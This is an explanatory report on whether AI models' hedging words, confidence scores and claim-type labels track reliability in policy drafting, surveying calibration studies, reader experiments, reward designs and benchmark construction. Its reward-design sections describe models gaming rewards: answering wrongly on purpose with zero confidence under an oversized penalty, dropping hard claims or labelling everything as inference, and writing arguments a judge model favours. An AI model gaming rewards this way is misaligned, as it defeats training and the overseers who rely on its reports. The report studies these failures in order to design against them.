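The accuracy of answers with a given marker, such as "fairly certain", varied mostly with the difficulty of the dataset and was lower on hard questions. This is a problem for policy briefs, which mix subjects of very different difficulty. Statements marked "probably" might be right 85% of the time in a paragraph about what a well-known statute requires and 60% of the time in the next paragraph, about how a court would interpret it, and a reader would have no way to tell the difference.

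Liu and colleagues also criticise the models for failing to express strong doubt, because only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a marker that accompanied correct answers less than 10% of the time. This seems unfair, since some datasets consist of yes-or-no questions, on which even a guess is right half the time.

### Do the words track the model's own confidence?

Even a model that is often wrong could match its wording to its own confidence, hedging when that confidence is low and not when it is high. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this in 13 models on 11 datasets. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If 3 of 10 did, its confidence was 0.7. They then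 averaged the confidence over all the sentences in which the model had used a given marker.

This measures consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time counts as fully confident. The results still resemble those for accuracy. The error was between 0.08 and 0.16 on questions from the same dataset and between 0.12 and 0.29 across datasets, and it was larger across datasets for every model. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

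Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but also one of the narrowest spreads of confidence between markers. If a model uses both "perhaps" and "almost certainly" when its confidence is about 0.9, the confidence behind each word is easy to predict, but the choice of word tells readers little about how confident the model is.

When Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge at all" as a marker, most models kept their markers in a similar order from one dataset to another, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more (1 would mean the same order every time). Without it, the correlation fell for four of the five models whose results the paper singles out. It fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The earlier study of accuracy had found an average correlation of 0.21.

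A reader can therefore learn more from whether a model hedged than from which hedge it chose. This is a reason to doubt that a drafting model should use seven levels of likelihood, at least without further training. A prompt telling models that they had good access to their own uncertainty made the markers harder to tell apart in all four models the researchers tried it on.

In both studies, the models answered questions with known answers. Some claims in policy writing can also be checked against a known answer, such as the date a law takes effect, and forecasts can be checked eventually. But an inference such as "publication alone will probably not keep developers honest" has no known answer, so it is hard to establish how often a model's "probably" is right for such claims.

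### Can models judge how sure the experts are?

A policy brief also has to convey how well supported other people's findings are. Models can be tested on this using the IPCC's reports, in which experts assigned confidence levels to many statements. For *CLIMATEX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 of these statements, removed the labels and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high confidence.

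On a test set of 300 statements, GPT-4 chose the right confidence level 44.3% of the time, or 47.0% when given four worked examples. Three people without expertise in climate science were right about 36% of the time. All three models in the study assigned too much confidence to low- and medium-confidence statements, which is a serious fault in a policy brief because readers most need to know which findings are weak.

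The models told the levels apart about twice as well in the report published before GPT-3.5's training data ended as in the two published afterwards. This suggests they partly remembered the labels instead of judging the evidence. The reports also cover different subjects, which may explain some of the gap.

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, the same team (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) repeated the test with newer models. Of the models without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 48.7%. With 300 statements, the margin of error is nearly 6 points either way, so this score is hardly distinguishable from GPT-4's 47.0% two years earlier. A very small model that the team had fine-tuned on the other IPCC statements scored 53.7%.

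When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a larger budget for reasoning about each statement, it became more overconfident, and beyond a modest budget its accuracy declined. They tested this on only one model, which has since been replaced, so the result may not hold for current models. Still, it is consistent with the finding that asking models to explain their probability words did not bring their use of those words closer to people's.

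Access to a search engine raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues attribute this to the model retrieving relevant evidence. A simpler explanation is that it found the IPCC's own sentence, with the label at the end, since the reports are freely available online. If so, the model was copying the experts' judgment, and the score shows little about how well a model can judge evidence that no expert panel has rated. A drafting model should still copy the confidence a source states, just as it should take a law's status from a register.

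### How much do readers respond to labels?

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and 77% rated it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about a legal matter. But asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the least common ways they checked its answers.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either correct or wrong, and it came with one of these:

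- no indicator;
- a label underneath with "high" or "low" confidence;
- the same information in a separate, more prominent bubble;
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%;
- icons showing the sources;
- source icons with a sentence indicating that experts agreed or that the reader should double-check.

Participants rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was correct, and rated the chatbot again.

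Before readers learned the truth, they trusted answers with a confidence label most, answers with source icons second, and answers with a percentage least. The percentage trailed the other two by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations. With a difference that small, a random person from the more trusting group would trust the answer more than a random person from the other group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. No indicator changed trust significantly compared with showing none.

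The chatbot's confidence level had little effect either. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), people gave high-confidence answers an average of 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62. So on average, people thought even the low-confidence answers were more accurate than not.

After participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, while correctness made a difference of 1.94 standard deviations. This makes sense, because readers who already know whether an answer is right don't need a clue about it. Readers of a policy brief seldom find out so quickly, so the ratings participants gave before they knew are the better guide to how those readers would react.

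The experiment also could not show whether confidence labels help when they match reliability. The researchers varied correctness and confidence independently, so some wrong answers were labelled "high confidence" and others "low". A reader who followed the labels would have done no better than one who ignored them. Participants also could not open the sources or look anything up. The results do show that a label on its own changes first impressions only slightly.

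One reason may be that readers misunderstand the percentages. The eight users Warren and colleagues interviewed variously took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or how closely it followed its source. Some switched between these readings during the interview. One participant took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified" and saw no need to check again. Intelligence agencies took years to separate likelihood from analytic confidence, so a bare "85% confident" is unlikely to be clear to everyone.

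The subject of the answer affected trust more than the indicator did. People trusted the medical answers 0.25 standard deviations less than the gardening ones. A few months earlier, in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) had reviewed experiments on how people use AI advice and found none that varied the type of content within a single design, so this comparison is useful new evidence.

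Their review also suggests which cues are worth including. General warnings that an AI can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, such a warning did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Citing sources and making inconsistencies visible were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, probably because both make checking easier. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task.

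In a policy brief, a general warning such as "this draft may contain errors" is therefore likely to achieve little. A specific note such as "This is my reading of the penalty clause; no court has ruled on it" shows readers which claim to check and why. The review found that only a few studies had tested such specific cues, and none of the studies it covers looked at labels for law, findings, inferences or proposals.

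### "Believe", "know" and the bare statement

Wording can also change what kind of claim a reader thinks a sentence makes. Chuey, Luo and Markman ran eight studies with 2,785 people, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Epistemic language in news headlines shapes readers' perceptions of objectivity* (2024). Participants read headlines in one of three forms:

- "Tortoise breeders *believe* tortoises are becoming more popular pets";
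- "Tortoise breeders *know* tortoises are becoming more popular pets";
- "Tortoises are becoming more popular pets".

Participants rated whether each claim was true and whether it was objective, meaning that it has a correct answer. In all eight studies, they judged the "believe" version more subjective than either of the other two. This held for unfamiliar, uncontroversial topics and for climate change. The verb had only a small, inconsistent effect on whether they thought the claim was true.

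This result matters for attribution drift. When a summary drops "the senator believes that", readers may be no more likely to accept the claim, but they will probably see it as a question of fact rather than one person's view. Researchers could miss this effect if they asked only whether readers believed the summary.

Attribution can also make a finding sound weaker than it is. "Researchers believe that audits reduce incidents" might make a measured result sound like an opinion. "Know" avoids that but commits the writer to the claim. A verb that describes the work, as in "researchers found in 40 companies that", would probably be better, but Chuey and colleagues didn't test one. They compared only belief, knowledge and the statement without attribution.

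Readers respond differently to tentative wording. In *Epistemic Beliefs, Language, and Sources*, a study of statements about global warming, people who put little faith in intuition believed statements worded with certainty more than tentative ones. A brief with honest hedges may therefore persuade some readers less than a rival brief without them, which gives its author a reason to leave the hedges out.

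### Do labels make the other claims look more certain?

If a brief marks some sentences as inferences, readers may assume that everything else is established. Misinformation researchers call a similar risk the *implied truth effect*. When a platform puts warnings on some false headlines, people may judge the unmarked ones to be more accurate. A label such as "inference" differs from those warnings, though, because it doesn't imply that a claim is false.

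None of the experiments on AI answers described above tests this directly. Warren and colleagues included answers without any indicator, and people did not trust them significantly more or less than labelled ones. But each participant saw only one answer, so nobody saw a labelled claim next to an unlabelled one. The headline studies are slightly more relevant. They show that people treat a bare statement as more objective than the same statement introduced as a belief, but not that seeing one wording changes how people read the other.

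Labelling only some inferences could make the rest look more like facts, and this risk is plausible enough to influence how a drafting tool uses labels. Suppose a brief contains 20 inferences and the model labels 17. If readers do contrast labelled statements with unlabelled ones, the three it missed will look more like facts than if it had labelled none. Those three are also likely to be the hardest to recognise as inferences, such as a reading of a statute that sounds like the statute itself.

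Marking every claim would remove the contrast between marked and unmarked claims but make a short brief tedious to read. A writer could instead state at the start what an unmarked sentence means, for example that it reports a law or a finding from the source named beside it. An editor could then see that an unmarked sentence without a source is incomplete, without judging what type of claim it makes.

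## Can training teach a model to mark its claims correctly?

Training can make a model much better at stating how sure it is, at least on questions with known answers. The main method changes the reward in reinforcement learning, because the usual reward encourages confident guessing. Teaching a model to mark a claim's type is a different task, and each type would need its own source of reward.

### Why rewarding correct answers encourages guessing

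Developers often train models to reason by giving them 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so a model that guesses with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 points more on average than one that admits ignorance. Stated confidence doesn't affect the score, so a lucky guess gets as many points as a well-founded answer.

One remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as some exams do. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version by Kalai and colleagues. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 70% sure would then lose 0.2 points on average by answering, so it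 should abstain, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2 points on average.

This scoring teaches a model when to answer, but it allows only an answer or silence. A policy brief often needs both the claim and a statement of how sure the writer is.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward was

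R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used. It is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected value is best when a forecaster reports the true probability.

To see why, suppose the answer has a probability p of being correct. The average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

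The model's choice of q affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when q equals p. Honest reporting therefore gives the lowest average penalty. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.30 for stating 1.0, and 0.25 for stating 0.5.

The reward also has to make the model choose its best answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, an honest model earns an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

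The squared penalty alone would not achieve this, because a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. The point awarded for a correct answer removes that incentive.

### What the reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked the information needed to answer. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

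The table gives accuracy and calibration error. To calculate the error, the researchers sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: error | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
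| The same, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correct answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the other datasets, the usual reward made the model's calibration worse than before training, while the new reward resulted in less than half the calibration error of the usual reward.

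An error of 0.21 is still large, because it means claims made with 80% confidence might be right only 60% of the time. Damani and colleagues also found that on unfamiliar subjects the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. The second model, trained only to estimate whether an answer was correct, performed nearly as well as the new reward on those subjects. A developer who can't retrain the main model could use a second model like this instead.

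The new reward reduced error much more than the prompt did. Telling the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis. Prompts also left much of the certainty distortion in rewritten texts, so training is probably the better way to address both problems.

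### When the penalty is too large

A small change to the formula can undo the benefit. Suppose a developer doubles the squared penalty. A model that gives its best answer and honestly reports its chance p of being right then gets an average reward of p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of 0, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer would probably be wrong.

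Tan and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They trained three small models with different rewards on questions about texts and mathematics. The table gives the accuracy of one of them, Qwen 2.5 3B, on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. The difficulty of a question depends on how many relevant paragraphs remain.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
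| Correct answers and squared penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correct answers and doubled penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correct answers and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The doubled penalty reduced accuracy by the largest proportion on the hardest questions, as the formula predicts. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. The doubled penalty drove accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but hardly affected it on another, and the study does not establish why.

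The abstract of *Beyond Binary Rewards* states that the proof covers any "bounded, proper scoring rule". The doubled penalty is bounded and proper, but it fails. The full theorem also requires the reward for a correct answer to be large enough relative to the penalty, a condition the abstract omits. A developer who relied on the abstract could build a reward that teaches a model to give up.

In policy work, this fault would do the most harm on questions such as how a court would interpret an untested clause. A marked inference on such a question can be useful in a brief, but a model trained with the wrong reward would learn not to offer one.

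Rewards can also encourage caution without encouraging deliberate errors. Tan and colleagues designed several under which a model still does best by reporting its confidence honestly, but overstating confidence is penalised more than understating it by the same amount. Models trained with these rewards tended to be less overconfident. An agency might reasonably want this caution for claims about legal duties, where a false "must" can be expensive.

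### Confidence for each sentence

A brief makes many claims, so one confidence score for the whole text is of little use to the reader. In *LoVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model compared the sentence with Wikipedia pages or search results, and the reward was higher when the score matched the result of that check. The reward used a logarithmic penalty, so a false sentence was penalized far more if the model had given it a high score than a low one.

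The researchers tested two versions. One used reinforcement learning with a copy of the model as the fact-checker, because a stronger fact-checker would have cost too much. The other learned from pairs of texts with identical sentences, one with the fact-checker's scores and one with random wrong scores. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on two sets of topics. The error is how far the scores were from the fact-checker's verdicts, and the rank correlation measures whether better-supported sentences got higher scores.

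| Method | Topics from chatbot users: error | Rank correlation | Biographies: error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.0% | 0.09 | 24.1% | 0.01 |
| Comparing repeated answers | 21.5% | 0.57 | 29.5% | 0.64 |
| Copying correctly scored examples | 15.1% | 0.59 | 26.1% | 0.59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.2% | 0.63 | 11.1% | 0.69 |
| Preference pairs | 5.4% | 0.62 | 6.1% | 0.67 |

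The first row shows why an evaluation needs both measures. The untrained model had a low error on the first set, but its scores barely distinguished true sentences from false ones. It probably gave most sentences similar scores that happened to be near the average.

Copying good examples taught the models to rank sentences, but their scores were still too inaccurate. This matters for policy drafting because a developer would probably first try fine-tuning a model on well-marked briefs. To score accurately enough in this test, models also had to learn from badly marked examples or from the consequences of their own scores.

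The reward for confidence penalised misplaced confidence in false sentences, but did not directly penalise the sentences for being false. By Tan and colleagues' reasoning, that could encourage the model to make deliberate errors and give them low confidence scores. But Zhang and colleagues report that the answers stayed as long and as accurate as before. This may be because they also rewarded informative answers and penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

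These scores show how likely a sentence is to be true, but not what type of claim it makes. If a sentence combines a finding with an inference, the reader can't tell from a 6 which part to doubt. Zhang and colleagues trained only for factual accuracy and name law as a subject for future work.

### Marks inside the model's reasoning

*It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the AI company Pleias and several universities, describes small models trained on SYNTH, a collection of machine-written questions, reasoning and answers based on about 58,700 Wikipedia articles. The reasoning uses one symbol for steps that are certain and another for uncertain ones. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to always answer confidently.

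The researchers asked the models what they knew about 500 topics and checked each fact in the answers against Wikipedia. They classified an answer as confident or uncertain according to which symbol appeared more often in the reasoning behind it.

| Model size (parameters) | Facts supported, confident reasoning | Facts supported, uncertain reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 17% | 17% |
| 350 million | 35% | 25% |
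| 600 million | 44% | 40% |
| 13 billion | 50% | 41% |

In the three larger models, the symbols carried some information about accuracy. The 350-million-parameter model had the widest gap, although the paper describes the separation as cleanest in the larger models. Even when the largest model's reasoning was mostly confident, the Wikipedia article supported only half its claims and neither confirmed nor contradicted most of the rest.

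This test is weaker than it looks. The symbols mark individual steps, but the researchers compared whole answers, so the results don't show whether the model marked the right claims as uncertain. The symbols also appear in the reasoning, so a reader who sees only the final text would miss them. Nobody rewarded the models for using the symbols correctly, so it is mildly encouraging that the symbols carried any information.

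### Fine-tuning on policy briefs

In *Sci2Pol*, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models to turn scientific papers into briefs for policymakers. They started with 5.6 million policy documents and used OpenAI's o3 model to select 639 that each centred on a single scientific paper. To produce the training data, o3 then rewrote these documents in the style of three briefs by experts.

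The models' average scores on 18 tasks rose by between 2.0 and 7.6 points. The largest of these models, Gemma 3 27B, averaged 73.43, against 73.35 for the much bigger DeepSeek-V3. That gap is far smaller than the reported uncertainty of more than a point, though the paper reports that Gemma "surpasses" DeepSeek-V3.

Some scores also fell, which the average does not show. Gemma 3 27B improved from 74.6 to 86.4 at summarising parts of papers but fell from 84.8 to 81.5 on the writing tasks. Its score for writing complete briefs rose by about 3 points, while its score for describing a study's methods fell from 88.1 to 67.3. Readers need the methods to judge how far a finding applies.

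In one task, the models classified sentences as policy problems, research findings, study methods, policy implications or none of these. After training in writing briefs, accuracy fell from 55.1% to 42.6% for the smallest model, rose from 88.2% to 88.7% for the next, and fell from 82.1% to 80.1% for the largest. The training did not clearly improve the models' ability to tell findings from implications.

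The scoring did not directly reward them for marking the difference either. An LLM judge graded each full brief on context, unsupported claims, readability and whether policymakers could act on it. The criteria for findings also covered scope and limits. These criteria discouraged invented numbers and unsupported causal claims, but none covered whether a reader could tell the study's findings from the writer's recommendations. A brief whose claims were all traceable to the paper could score well even if it worded every recommendation as a finding.

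The experts' own briefs also mix types. One, on fossil fuel subsidies, lists these two points under policy implications:

- efforts to remove the subsidies fail more than 90% of the time;
- governments should concentrate on the most damaging fuels, especially coal.

The first is a finding and the second is a proposal. Human readers can usually tell them apart by the wording, but a model trained on such lists will learn that a single heading can cover both. Someone would need to mark each sentence before the text could be used to fine-tune a model to label claims.

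### Where a reward for each claim type could come from

The studies above reward a model for knowing whether a claim is true. Rewarding a model for marking claim types requires a way to determine the correct type. The table sets out a possible design, which is inferred from the evidence in this and earlier sections and does not describe a working system.

| Claim type | What could supply the reward | What a correct mark would include | Main weakness |
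|---|---|---|---|
| Established law | A dated official register | Jurisdiction, legal status and date | Registers have gaps and delays |
| Empirical finding | The cited passage | The study, its scope and the certainty it expresses | Judges misread passages |
| Writer's inference | Stated premises, each with its own source | The fact that the writer inferred it, and how surely | No record settles whether the conclusion follows |
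| Proposal | A document from the person or body proposing it | Who proposes what to whom | Similar proposals are easy to confuse |

For legal claims, a program could compare the model's label with the register, without an LLM judge. The training examples should include the same rule on different dates, so that the model can't succeed by treating every old document as repealed. They should leave out rules whose register entries are incomplete. In Shah and colleagues' test, judges that saw a false "in force" entry caught fewer outdated citations than judges that saw no entry, and a model in training could also learn to rely on false entries.

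To check a finding, a judge would have to compare the claim with the passage, and judges are often wrong about single sentences. Random mistakes matter less in training than in a published verdict, because they partly cancel out over thousands of examples. But if the judge makes the same mistake every time, such as accepting "audits reduce incidents" for a study of 40 companies, the model will learn to leave out that the study covered only 40 companies.

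**Inferences** are the hardest to reward. A judge could check first that each premise has support and then that the premises make the conclusion reasonable. The first check resembles the one for findings. The second depends on the judge's own reasoning, so the model may learn to write arguments that the judge rates highly. Forecasts are easier because their outcomes eventually become known, and the squared penalty could then reward honest probabilities directly.

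Proposals need only a document that shows who made them, but the program must not confuse Anthropic's October draft bill with Amodei's November essay.

The reward from Damani and colleagues could also apply to the labels. Suppose 60% of trained annotators would label the sentence "New York's Act lets smaller developers mislead the public without penalty", an interpretation of the Act, as inference, and 40% would label it as law. A model that chooses "inference" with a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.6², or 0.36 points, on average. Choosing "law" with a confidence of 0.4 earns 0.16. The model therefore does best by choosing the likelier label and using its confidence to show that people disagree. However, it would learn the annotators' majority view, including any mistake most of them share.

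In drafting, unlike question-answering, the model chooses which claims to make. It gets a higher reward for claims it can label with confidence, so it could raise its average by leaving out difficult inferences and filling the brief with statutory dates. The reward would therefore also have to cover whether the brief answers the reader's question. The model could also exploit the reward by labelling everything an inference, and a good test has to detect this.

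Two results suggest that such training could work. Fine-tuning raised a small model's accuracy at identifying sentence types in court opinions to about 85%, and retraining on preferred summaries halved the gap in how faithfully models reported claims they disagreed with. Neither result involved all four claim types or a complete draft.

### The argument that text alone is not enough

A reward can work only if someone can tell honest marks from dishonest ones. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, use two theorems to argue that a supervisor who sees only a model's text can't always do so.

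The first theorem concerns a model that sees only the question. In Mason and Anand's example, someone asks what a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model must report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. Because the question is the same in both cases, the model's probability of reporting a conclusion is also the same, and so is its probability of declining. These two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the model can't respond correctly more than half the time in both cases.

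The second theorem assumes that the model has access to documents but the supervisor can do only a limited amount of checking. If finding out whether a plausible claim is invented would exceed that limit, the supervisor sees the same text and gives the same reward whether the claim is true or false, so training can't teach the model the difference. Adding more judges doesn't help if each sees only the previous judge's output.

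The proofs follow from the definitions, and a computer has checked them. The definitions and assumptions are more open to question.

First, they leave no room for expressed doubt. A model can answer or abstain, but it can't write "I have found no source for this study". Most people would call that statement honest whether or not the study exists, but by Mason and Anand's definition it is dishonest if the study exists, because the model failed to give the conclusion. The first theorem therefore shows that a model can't know everything from the question alone, but it doesn't show whether a model can mark what it doesn't know.

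The first theorem also assumes that the world had no influence on the model before the question arrived. But the model's training data may have included information about the study. The theorem applies better to events after training, such as the signing of a bill last week, for which a drafting model needs retrieval anyway.

The second theorem depends on how difficult claims are to check. Many claims in policy writing are easy to check, since a program can look up a statute's status or open a cited page. The supervisor can also check one claim in ten at random and reward only those. This cuts the expected reward for every claim to a tenth, but honest confidence still earns the most. Random checks fail only for claims that nobody has a practical way to settle, and the theorem does apply to those, which include many inferences about policy.

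The paper describes its scope inconsistently. According to the abstract, the results hold whatever the training procedure. A later remark limits them to checking a model already in use and excludes retraining for honesty, because annotators can spend as long as they need on each example during retraining. This is a significant concession, since the second theorem is about learning.

Mason and Anand also report that four small models were more confident when they were wrong. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher stated confidence only 28–36% of the time. The model that Damani and colleagues trained to state its confidence accurately reached 69% on HotpotQA and 68% on other datasets. The questions differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that confidence stated in text need not be higher for wrong answers.

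The paper's practical results are more useful for policy drafting than its theorems. Mason and Anand tested four models on 200 questions, half of them unanswerable. They checked only the answers that looked most suspicious, and tried three ways of choosing them.

| How the supervisor chose which answers to check | Accuracy after checking 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.8% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
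| Longest answers first | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| Most uncertain word choices first | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| Uncertain word choices, plus a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

The last two methods use a model's probabilities for each next word, which many commercial providers don't release. Checking a random 30% would have reached about 83% if every check corrected the error it found. Using length, which anyone can see in the text, therefore gained about 5 points over random checking, and the internal signal added about 3 more.

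The internal signal failed on citations because the models showed less uncertainty when inventing references than when recalling real ones. A simple lookup worked better for citations. Mason and Anand recommend attaching a checkable source to each claim, and their impossibility result doesn't apply to systems that do this. Their recommendation matches the design above for law, findings and proposals, but inferences remain the hard case.

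### Does the training carry over to new documents?

A drafting model will have to handle statutes, agencies and arguments that were not in its training examples. In Damani and colleagues' study, calibration error was seven times as high on other datasets as on HotpotQA (0.21 against 0.03). Zhang and colleagues' scores held up better on other encyclopedic descriptions and short trivia questions, but those were all tests of general knowledge. Neither result shows that a model trained on US state laws would correctly mark claims about an EU regulation.

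Damani and colleagues also found that a brief round of imitation before reinforcement learning can reduce accuracy. For a model trained on mathematics, it cut the calibration error on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The researchers suspect that the model forgot some of what it had known. A developer who teaches a model to label claims should therefore check that it still gets the claims right.

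Training on examples that closely resemble the test may teach little beyond the test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to behave well in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a quite different task, cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

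That study concerned misconduct, so the lesson may not fully apply to claim labels, but the same risk seems plausible. A model trained on New York bills could learn that "effective January 1" signals an enacted law, although bills contain start dates too. Training that also explains why a start date doesn't prove enactment, or that has the model advise a compliance officer on what to check, might carry over better to unfamiliar documents. Developers could test this by keeping whole jurisdictions and document types out of the training data.

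Kutasov and colleagues also improved model behaviour by training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The instructions in such documents may therefore affect how models mark their claims. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. In the 2025 versions of its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI told models to express uncertainty when that uncertainty should affect what the user does.

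Both rules cover how certain a claim is, but not what type it is. A passage explaining the four claim types, with reasons and examples, would be easy to add to either document, and developers could measure whether training on it changed the models' drafts.

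## How should claim labels be tested?

A developer who trains a model to mark its claims needs drafts in which the type of every claim is known. As of December 2026, no public benchmark appears to test all four claim types in governance drafting, so the developer would have to build one. Research on fact-checking shows how to split a text into claims, and intelligence agencies have experience rating written analysis.

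### Choosing the drafting tasks

Each task should give the model a question, a fixed set of sources and a date. One might be "Brief a state senator on AI developers' reporting duties, as of December 5, 2026", with a statute, a pending bill, a study and an opinion essay attached. Because the sources are fixed, experts can read everything the model had and identify which claims came from a source and which the model added. Open web search would be more realistic, but the experts would have to reconstruct every search.

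Some existing collections could supply tasks. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) pairs recommendations from 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and child protection with the evidence behind each one. Models then drafted recommendations from the evidence, and one of the two prompts told them to leave out context and rationale. A test of labels should ask for the rationale, since most of the inferences will be there.

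A test can also use invented laws, so that models can't answer from memory. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) describes a policy test in which the designers first fixed the facts of each case and a program derived the right answer from them. Other models then turned the facts into prose without seeing that answer. The answers are certain to be right only if the prose matches the facts, so the match must be checked separately. A model could do well on invented policies and badly on real ones, so a good test would include both.

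That project also shows how wording can reveal the answer. On one part of the test, a simple classifier given the user's request but not the policy got 73.3% right, above the ceiling of 41.7%. A test of claim labels would have the same fault if every proposal contained "should" and every statement of law named a statute. The designer can check for this by training a classifier on the sentences alone, and can rewrite the items if the classifier does well.

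### Splitting a draft without losing the qualifier

Experts can't label a draft until someone has divided it into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a Microsoft system that does this in three stages:

1. *Selection* keeps the parts of a sentence that evidence could verify and discards the rest.
2. *Disambiguation* resolves unclear references from the context, and discards the sentence if readers would probably disagree about its meaning.
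3. *Decomposition* divides what is left into claims that make sense on their own.

Claimify, which splits text into claims, was tested on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. With GPT-4o, 99.0% of its claims followed from the source text, compared with 89.1% for the weakest of three other methods. A splitter that distorts 11% of claims would be too inaccurate for comparing two drafting systems that mislabel 10% and 15% of theirs.

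Claimify was built for fact-checking, however, so its selection stage removes much of what a label test has to examine. Its instructions treat "Technological progress should be inclusive" and "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as containing nothing verifiable. In a policy brief, the same rule would delete the writer's own proposals and many of the inferences. The selection stage also trims sentences that are only partly verifiable. "New York's Act takes effect in January, which shows that states now lead on AI safety" would probably become "New York's Act takes effect in January", and the test would then not penalize the system that wrote the sentence for leaving the inference unmarked.

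A label test can drop Claimify's selection stage with little loss. Without that stage, 98.0% of the claims still followed from the text. Claimify's coverage score fell from 83.7% to 54.4%, but the score is lower when a splitter keeps opinions, which a label test should include. The decomposition instructions would also need rewriting, because they cover only verifiable claims.

A careless split can also change a claim's type, as these made-up examples show.

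| Sentence in the draft | Careless split | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei argues that pausing AI development is infeasible. | Pausing AI development is infeasible. | Whose opinion it is |
| The bill would require annual audits. | Developers must have annual audits. | The legal status |
| Audits may reduce incidents. | Audits reduce incidents. | The hedge |
| Because few people read safety frameworks, publishing them changes little. | Few people read safety frameworks. Publishing them changes little. | The reasoning |

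In each case the draft marked its claim correctly, but an expert who saw only the split version would conclude that it hadn't.

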